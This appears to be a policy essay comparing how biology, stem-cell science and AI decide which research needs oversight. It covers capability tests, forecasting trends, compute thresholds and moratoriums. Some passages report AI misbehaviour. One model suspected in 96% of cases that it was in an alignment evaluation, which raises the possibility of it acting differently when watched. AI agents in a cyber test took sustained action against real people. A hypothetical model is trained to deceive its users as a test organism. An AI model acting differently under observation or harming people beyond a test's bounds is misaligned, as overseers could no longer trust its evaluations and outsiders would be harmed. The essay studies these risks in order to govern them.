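All the evidence for the danger is indirect, because nobody can test the main claim without building a mirror organism. But researchers can safely test parts of it, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, so they can improve the argument without taking that risk. Scientists have continued the discussion at international meetings. By December 2025 the US National Academies were reviewing the biosecurity of synthetic cells and mirror life (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*). The US ban on federal funding for the most dangerous life-science research now covers mirror organisms too.

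Stem cell scientists have looked ahead to moral problems in a similar way. In 2017 the geneticist George Church and colleagues pointed out that an embryo model need not go through the stages of a normal embryo in order, so a limit defined by those stages could fail to cover such a model. Laboratories reported much more complete embryo models in 2023. As with mirror life, the forecasters reasoned from how the models would be built and didn't need to know when that would happen.

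### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

AI developers can rarely reason this way, because they don't know before training what a model will be able to do. They train it and then test it. A capability evaluation has three parts.

Testers begin with a threat scenario, such as a person with little training who wants to make a dangerous virus, and divide it into steps: finding information, planning, obtaining DNA, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result. They also have to decide who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues point out that a lone amateur mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group may be able to act on the same information. State programmes have less to gain in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement in their abilities could matter more.

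The testers then choose a task that stands in for one of the steps and measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with AI than without it. In the studies that Chan and colleagues review, the measured uplift depends a lot on the task.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI study of 100 people answering questions about creating biological threats, some of them with GPT-4 | Internet only | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
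| Planning a biological attack, in a RAND exercise | No AI | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Laboratory tasks that model part of making a virus, by 153 novices, some with AI models from mid-2025 | No AI | No significant gain in finishing the tasks; modest gains in partial progress |
| Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, by novices | Internet only | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
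| Specialised questions about virology laboratory problems, answered by the AI alone | Virologists, each in their own area | 43.8% correct for the best model, 22.1% for the virologists |

In these studies, AI helps much more with tasks on a screen than with work at a laboratory bench. A later analysis argues that the bench results understate the danger, because current frontier models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA. Both findings could be true, since models have improved since mid-2025 and a novice may fail to carry out even accurate guidance. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the uplift figures directly, because the studies measure different things.

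The last part is a threshold, a result at which the developer has agreed in advance to act. The AI company Anthropic has a policy that defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. The company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that they are improving this fast because AI is automating the research, rather than because of extra computing power.

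In its filing for a stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent months investigating the question inside the company. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Agreeing on a threshold in advance removes the argument about what level of danger matters, but people can still disagree about whether the company has reached it.

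### How the tests fail

Tests can miss abilities that a model already has. Chan and colleagues report that a model can perform much better when software lets it plan and use other tools, so testing the model without that software can be falsely reassuring. People can also add abilities later. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

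A low score is reassuring only if the test is at least as easy as the dangerous task. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, their high scores no longer mean much and harder tests are needed, which are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

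A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI examined before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but nobody can safely assume that it would behave the same way when it thought the situation was real. Uranium and bacteria can't recognise a test, so this is probably the weakest point in the comparison between an AI evaluation and a laboratory safety test.

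Testing can also be dangerous. During one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Virologists face a similar trade-off, since a researcher who alters a virus to learn whether it could become dangerous may create a dangerous one.

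The timing of tests is another weakness. Developers and governments have concentrated on testing models before release, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The company may already be using the model to write its code at that stage.

### Forecasting from trends

Tests only cover models that already exist. To look further ahead, forecasters measure many models in the same way and extend the trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success.

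METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can work reliably for 27 hours. It will fail about half the tasks of that length.

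In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this trend continues, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, and the best public model of November 2027 would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

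The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading the horizons alongside plots that show where difficulty levels off like this.

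A bigger question is whether success at these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's software tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason. METR's update included tasks that need more judgement. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

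The writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates derived from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at roughly 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges possible objections, for example that staff may give models impossible tasks or that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

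Naam's evidence is strong evidence against using the trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is weaker evidence against using the trend to forecast cyberattacks, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, much as it is easy to check the results of METR's tasks. An overseer should therefore choose a measure that suits each danger instead of using a single "AI progress" line for both.

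### Why the forecast dates keep moving

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecasts of this kind. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group has since publicly checked its predictions against events, which few forecasters do. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

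In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts barely changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

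Three months later they changed their minds sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company would rather rely entirely on such a system than employ the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

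METR's investigation of Anthropic was the largest reason. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

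Cotra roughly estimates that researchers' contribution would have to rise tenfold to double the rate of AI progress, if computing power grows no faster than before. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so the methods would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

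The estimate rests on one company's figures and a simple model of how research works, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues used several other methods in November, and most gave dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods extend recent trends at the same few companies.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster connected with METR discussed a model released in February 2026 that had solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time. The forecaster wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In November, the best public model METR had tested still failed about half of 27-hour tasks, although METR had by then switched to a harder set of tasks.

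It makes more sense for overseers to decide what should happen when a model reaches a given ability than to tie the rules to a predicted date. Waiting for forecasters to agree on a date would take too long, and acting on each new forecast would mean revising the rules every few months.

### What makes people act on a warning

People acted on the mirror-life warning within about two years, while Szilárd's 1933 idea led to almost nothing for five years. Part of the reason is that the biologists could explain each step from a mirror protein to an infection that the body fails to stop, and critics could dispute particular steps. Szilárd had not found an element that would sustain his chain reaction, and physicists took him much more seriously once they had uranium. Some AI warnings also describe a mechanism whose steps specialists can test, such as a model helping a novice make a virus. A forecast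 that AI will soon outdo all researchers is much less specific about how people would be harmed.

Whether people believe a warning also depends on who gives it. Adamala had something to lose from the mirror-life warning, and Szilárd needed Einstein's name to reach Roosevelt. Eminent people disagree about the dangers of AI, and many of those with the best evidence work for companies that profit when investors think their models are powerful. METR is more independent, but readers have to accept much of its most important assessment without being able to check it.

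The difference in how much people would have to give up may explain even more. No industry depended on mirror bacteria, so funders could refuse to fund them and lose very little. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would require a very large sacrifice from companies and from governments that fear falling behind. A proposal to give up so much needs far stronger evidence than the warning about mirror life did.

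Alarmed and sceptical people largely agree on a more modest request, which is for better information. Naam disputes the forecasts but still calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, because nobody outside the company can check such an important claim. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. If that is true, publishing them would add to the danger that METR was trying to measure. The company could avoid this by showing the evidence in confidence to a government body able to act on it.

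## Deciding which research needs oversight

Forecasts and tests can show where danger might lie, but someone still has to decide which projects need extra scrutiny. Most research in all four fields is harmless, so regulators define the kinds of work that need oversight and ask researchers to check whether their projects qualify. The definition has to be broad enough to cover dangerous projects but not so broad that it stops useful work.

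Biologists have decided which research needs oversight by listing dangerous organisms and, more recently, by defining dangerous results. Stem cell scientists sort experiments into grades. AI law relies mostly on the amount of computing power used to train a model, and AI companies have added thresholds based on what a model can do.

### Lists of organisms

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) worked from a list. It applied to federally funded research on any of 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and highly pathogenic bird flu. The research also had to be likely to do at least one of seven things:

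- make the agent more harmful;
- disrupt immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine, without a medical or agricultural reason;
- make it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- make it more stable or easier to spread;
- change which species or tissues it infects;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an extinct agent from the list.

A project that met both conditions still had to fit the general definition of DURC.

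A biologist can check a list in a minute, without having to predict anything, but a list misses dangerous research on anything it leaves out. The 15 entries covered 13 diseases, because smallpox and botulism each appeared twice, and they included no coronavirus. A laboratory that made plague bacteria resistant to an antibiotic had to go through the oversight process, but one that did the same to tuberculosis bacteria did not.

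The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) tried to fix this by making the list much longer and adding a second category with no list. The second category covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, including one that gained that ability only through the experiment. The longer list included most of the microbes that need high-containment laboratories, but some familiar ones, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, were deliberately left off.

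Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave this version an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). But at a two-day workshop held by Gillum and Vogel, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have had to apply the policy complained that its language was ambiguous and that it gave too little practical guidance. They never saw how it would work in practice, because President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

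### Defined outcomes

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026. The White House released it eight days later, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), which says it replaces the limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on consequences. The policy applies to any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment.

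| Policy | Organisms covered | Results covered | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven | Someone could directly misuse the results to cause a serious, widespread threat |
| 2024, Category 1 | A much longer list, without tuberculosis | Nine | Someone could misuse the results with little or no modification |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or would after the experiment | Four | The work may produce, use or transfer an enhanced or extinct pathogen that seriously threatens public health or national security |
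| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Seven | The work could result in "significant negative societal consequences" |

The seven outcomes of 2026 are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012. With the list gone, the condition about consequences is almost the only thing that separates dangerous experiments from ordinary microbiology, and it is loose. The US government defines such consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. Another is trade losses in an agricultural commodity, which a fairly modest crop disease could cause. The definition also includes an "information hazard", so knowledge alone may be enough to meet the condition.

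The policy bans federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, and requires an independent body to review research that "could potentially" lead to one. It gives no figure for either, though it describes a "potential" outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Researchers are also expected to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. This makes it harder to tell in advance whether an experiment is covered, because sensible people can agree about the risk but disagree about the benefit.

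Defining outcomes allows the 2026 policy to cover organisms that nobody has made yet, such as mirror bacteria, which could hardly have appeared on a list of known pathogens. A footnote includes them under the first outcome, making an agent more harmful. That is an odd place for them, because a mirror bacterium would be a new kind of organism rather than a more harmful version of an existing one, but the footnote removes any doubt that the policy covers them.

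The ban doesn't cover computational research, such as building biological software or using it to design a new pathogen, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Biologists could reasonably draw the line there when turning a design into a virus was the hard part. That line is less reasonable if AI models can also guide people through the laboratory work. The government has at least promised a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

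### What happened to tuberculosis research

The government tried out a similar definition before it published the policy. After the May 2025 order, the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced how the agency would identify and stop dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), starts with research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or easier to transmit.

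In July 2025 the NIH suspended funding for about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, the agency's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the government had halted research long recognised as essential to public health. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research also attacked the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed very little risk to the public. Their objection is more telling than the society's, since a scientific society can be expected to defend its members' grants.

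Tuberculosis kills many people, so a project on it could match the wording, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects used no pathogen and studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal Science. The 40 projects were to stay suspended under the new policy.

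Officials may have applied the definition hastily and badly, and better guidance could prevent a repeat. But a good definition should hold up even when officials make mistakes, and this one gave the researchers little to appeal to. They could have pointed out that tuberculosis wasn't on the list in the 2012 policy, or cited the footnote that excludes it in the 2024 policy. Now they have to show that their work couldn't have significant negative consequences for society, which is much harder.

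Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 version, was less sure about this one. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the original report in Science, quotes him as saying that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Huxiu reports a more basic objection from Gronvall, that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. A rule based on outcomes therefore requires researchers to forecast results they may not be able to predict.

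Supporters of the policy can reply that the old lists missed things that mattered, and that a vague rule is better than a precise one with gaps. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that even the ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw some value in the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. How much damage the vagueness does depends largely on what happens to the research the rule covers. A vague rule is tolerable if it only triggers a short conversation with a committee, but this one can end a grant.

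### Graded categories

Stem cell scientists avoid some of this trouble because their guidelines sort research into five grades rather than simply into regulated and unregulated. The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sets out the grades.

| Category | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Exempt from specialised review, though ordinary laboratory committees still assess it | Routine work with stem cell lines; turning adult cells into stem cells; brain organoids |
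| 1B | Researchers report it, and usually nothing more happens | Human stem cells in animal embryos in a dish; making human eggs or sperm without fertilising them |
| 2 | Allowed only after a specialised committee approves it | Research on human embryos; deriving new embryonic stem cell lines; organised three-dimensional embryo models |
| 3A | Not allowed at present, because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo |
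| 3B | Prohibited | Putting an embryo model into a uterus; reproductive cloning |

Category 1B is a clever part of the scheme because it lets a committee learn about an emerging kind of research without delaying it. The ISSCR says it wants these reports partly to identify cases that may need full review later. The US pathogen policy has no comparable category for federally funded projects that are close to needing oversight. If the work becomes potentially dangerous, researchers must stop and involve their institution and funder.

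Grades still need boundaries, and the ISSCR got one of them wrong. Its 2021 guidelines separated "integrated" embryo models, which contained the cells of the embryo and all its supporting tissues, from "non-integrated" ones, which lacked some of them. Integrated models needed full review, while non-integrated models went into Category 1B. The ISSCR reasoned that a model without trophoblast, the tissue that forms much of the placenta, could never implant in a womb and so would probably not develop very far.

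Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain why this failed. The 2021 drafters treated missing tissue as a sign that a model had limited potential. They had only a few published models to go on, mostly made with mouse cells. Laboratories then found ways to skip the early stages and directly imitate an embryo around or after implantation. Some models without trophoblast still formed surprisingly organised structures, because researchers can supply the chemical signals that the missing tissues would have sent. Similar mouse models even developed the beginnings of a heart.

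In August 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction. All organised three-dimensional models of the human embryo now need review under Category 2, and more complex models should get more review. The same update moved two-dimensional cultures from Category 1B down to 1A, because nobody thought they could come close to an embryo. The revision covered only embryo models (ISSCR, 2025), and the society completed it about two months after its working group published its proposals. A professional society can act this quickly because it doesn't need a parliamentary vote.

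### Projects in pieces

The new boundary also has a gap. Committees normally review protocols, the written plans for particular sets of experiments, one at a time. *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* (Lewis and Holm, 2026) argues that a research programme could reach an advanced embryo model through a series of protocols, none of which obviously leads to one.

Suppose a laboratory develops a trophoblast organoid, a small cluster of placental tissue. This is Category 1A research, which is exempt from specialised oversight. Under a separate protocol, the laboratory builds a model of the womb lining to study why pregnancies fail. Both projects are ordinary and useful, and neither produces an embryo model. The ethically important step comes when someone combines such parts with stem cells that can form the embryo itself. By then, the laboratory may have done most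 of the work without a specialised committee hearing about it.

Lewis and Holm propose a consultation trigger. Researchers would send the committee a short notice when they plan to combine parts in a way that they intend, or should expect, to make a model more like a whole embryo. The committee would then decide whether the work needs a full review. Ordinary organoid research would stay exempt, even if someone could conceivably use it in an embryo model.

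They describe a way the rules could fail but don't identify a laboratory that has exploited it, so the gap may be small in practice. The current rules still require approval for the final step, when the pieces are combined. But the proposal would take little effort, and it deals with a problem that a stricter definition wouldn't solve, because each piece is harmless by itself.

Lewis and Holm also found the line between Categories 1A and 2 unclear. The guidelines exempt models of "specific stages of development" but require review of organised embryo models, and many constructs are arguably both. A gastruloid, for example, imitates how the body's main axis forms but lacks many of an embryo's tissues. Clark and colleagues list it as an example of Category 2, though the guidelines themselves contain no such list. Lewis and Holm would ask whether a model contains cells that can form the embryo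 and is meant to reproduce embryo-level organisation. They add that the ISSCR hasn't properly explained why embryo models need time limits at all. Without knowing what a line is for, a committee can't work out which side of it an unfamiliar construct belongs on.

### Computing power as a boundary for AI

AI law uses a boundary that biologists have never had, which is a quantity that a developer can work out before the project starts. Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a common rule of thumb for large language models gives the total as

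C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per weight to run through the model and another four to work out how the weights should change. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The model in the example would fall under the European rules for systemic risk but not the Californian law.

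The two laws also use their thresholds differently. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. In the EU the test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't meet that test, and the European Commission can designate one below it. The EU's approach is slower and more open to dispute, but it lets regulators adjust when the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

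A fixed threshold on training compute will probably stop working, for the same reason the ISSCR's distinction did. Computing power is a stand-in for capability, and developers keep finding other routes to capability. Better algorithms get more out of each operation. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Developers can also let a finished model use more computing power on each question, which improves its answers without adding to the training total. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models, while cheaper chips bring more developers over it, including some whose models are now far behind the frontier.

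The AI Act and California's rules are meant to stop a company from training a model to just under the computing limit and then finishing the job as a separate project. The Act's preamble counts all the computing power that goes into improving a model before its release, including the power used to generate artificial training data. California's rules count later fine-tuning along with the original training run. Both work much less well when different people do different parts of the work, for instance when one company publishes a model's weights and strangers adapt it.

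Despite these faults, and unlike the American pathogen policy, the number will usually give two honest people the same answer about the same training run, and they can get that answer before the training begins.

### Capability thresholds

Companies have mostly tried to define the danger directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. The rating is "Critical" if the model could, among other things, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. These definitions are narrower than "significant negative societal consequences" because they specify who the attacker is and what the model would enable them to do.

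Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. Those range from an open bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and full-body suits for viruses such as Ebola. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would be ASL-3 and need stronger security and stricter controls on use. The company left defining the higher levels for later.

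AI safety levels differ from biosafety levels in how they are assigned. Microbiologists know roughly how dangerous Ebola is from decades of outbreaks, so a laboratory can choose the level before the first sample arrives. An AI developer has to train a model before testing how dangerous it is, and those tests are imperfect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. This was a sensible precaution, but it shows that the boundary between levels was less sharp than a numbered scale suggests.

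In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version relies less on levels and more on published risk reports and thresholds for particular abilities, such as accelerating AI research. It also dropped the company's promise to hold back unilaterally if it couldn't provide the safeguards for the next level. So the best-known attempt to copy biosafety levels into AI lasted less than three years in its original form. Anthropic was changing rules that only it had to follow, whereas the ISSCR revised its categories for a whole field, after an outside scientific development, and mostly brought more research under review.

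### Three AI projects under each method

The differences are easier to see with some concrete projects. All three are hypothetical.

The first is a company's run to train a general-purpose model with a trillion weights on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

In the second, a safety researcher downloads a free model with 7 billion weights and trains it on another 10 million tokens so that it lies to its users in certain situations. The researcher wants to find out whether tests can detect the lying. AI researchers call a model like this a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The extra training takes about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, a trivial amount.

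The third is a biological design tool. A university group trains a model with 40 billion weights on 9 trillion letters of DNA to propose new genetic sequences. The model is about the size of the largest version of Evo 2, and the group likewise leaves viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Training takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

AI has no official list of dangerous projects, so this comparison uses a hypothetical one that names models trained on human viruses and models built for cyberattacks. For the outcome method, it uses a hypothetical rule modeled on the 2026 pathogen policy. The rule covers work that seeks to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, a model that helps with weapons or deceives its overseers, if the work could seriously harm society. The graded scheme exempts some projects, requires others to be reported and sends the rest to full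 review.

| Method | Large training run | Small deceptive model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Missed: it is neither kind of model | Missed | Missed, because the group left out human viruses |
| Defined outcomes | Probably caught, but nobody can be sure before training | Meets the first half of the rule; the second half is arguable | Arguable: depends on how easily someone could add the missing viruses |
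| Graded categories | Full review | Report only | Full review, or a report if it can't design anything like a virus |
| Computing power (EU and California) | Caught by both | Missed by both | Missed by both |
| Company capability thresholds | Caught, once tests show a dangerous ability | Missed: the model is too weak | Missed, unless the university adopts such a policy |

The list does worst, and adding to it would help only until someone thought of a new kind of project. A computing-power threshold catches the large training run reliably and early, which matters because that project has the widest range of possible harms. But it misses the deceptive model. Even if the original training of the downloaded model were counted, at perhaps 15 trillion tokens, the total would be around 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold.

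It is mostly fine if oversight misses the deceptive model, because the model can't do much harm and people need such research to learn whether their tests work. Of the three projects, this one resembles the tuberculosis project. Its author is openly trying to produce one of the forbidden outcomes, so an official who reads quickly could stop it. The official should consider what the model could do if it got out. A short report seems about right, with a duty to consult the reviewers again before repeating the experiment on a much stronger model or connecting the model to real users.

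The design tool is the more worrying miss because it falls outside current rules, not just a made-up list. The 2026 pathogen policy doesn't cover the project because it is purely computational, and the AI laws don't cover it because it is too small and isn't general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The design tool would have exceeded the biological threshold more than twenty times over, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

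Setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on more dangerous kinds of data is a good idea regardless of that order. Developers would still know in advance whether the rule applied to them, which is the main advantage of a compute threshold, and the rule would sensibly treat some materials as deserving more attention than others, as lists do. It would still miss people who later add human viruses to the published tool, because their fine-tuning might take very little computing power. Lewis and Holm's trigger would work better for them, since anyone who plans to combine a biological model with the data its makers deliberately left out should have to tell someone first.

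## Pausing research

When nobody yet knows how to do a dangerous kind of research safely, scientists or governments can call a moratorium, a temporary stop to a defined kind of research. In biology, three well-known moratoriums since 1974 held, at least among the people they covered. People in AI have been asking for something similar since 2023, with much less success.

### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg hadn't planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he couldn't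 be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

Berg's restraint didn't stop other scientists. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other researchers began asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalls in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. By then the US National Academy of Sciences had asked Berg to lead a committee on the problem.

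The committee's letter appeared in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they didn't already have, or new combinations of resistance;
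- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

They wanted researchers to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. They asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee that would test the hazards, find ways to prevent the organisms from spreading and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly anyone had done the relevant experiments.

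Cohen and Boyer both signed, although this meant giving up work in which they led the world. The rest of molecular biology continued. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can't be confirmed, but it is probably close to the truth for universities.

### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Most agreed that it should, with conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment and assigned experiments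 to them.

| Experiment | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
| Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal: laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | At least low: staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
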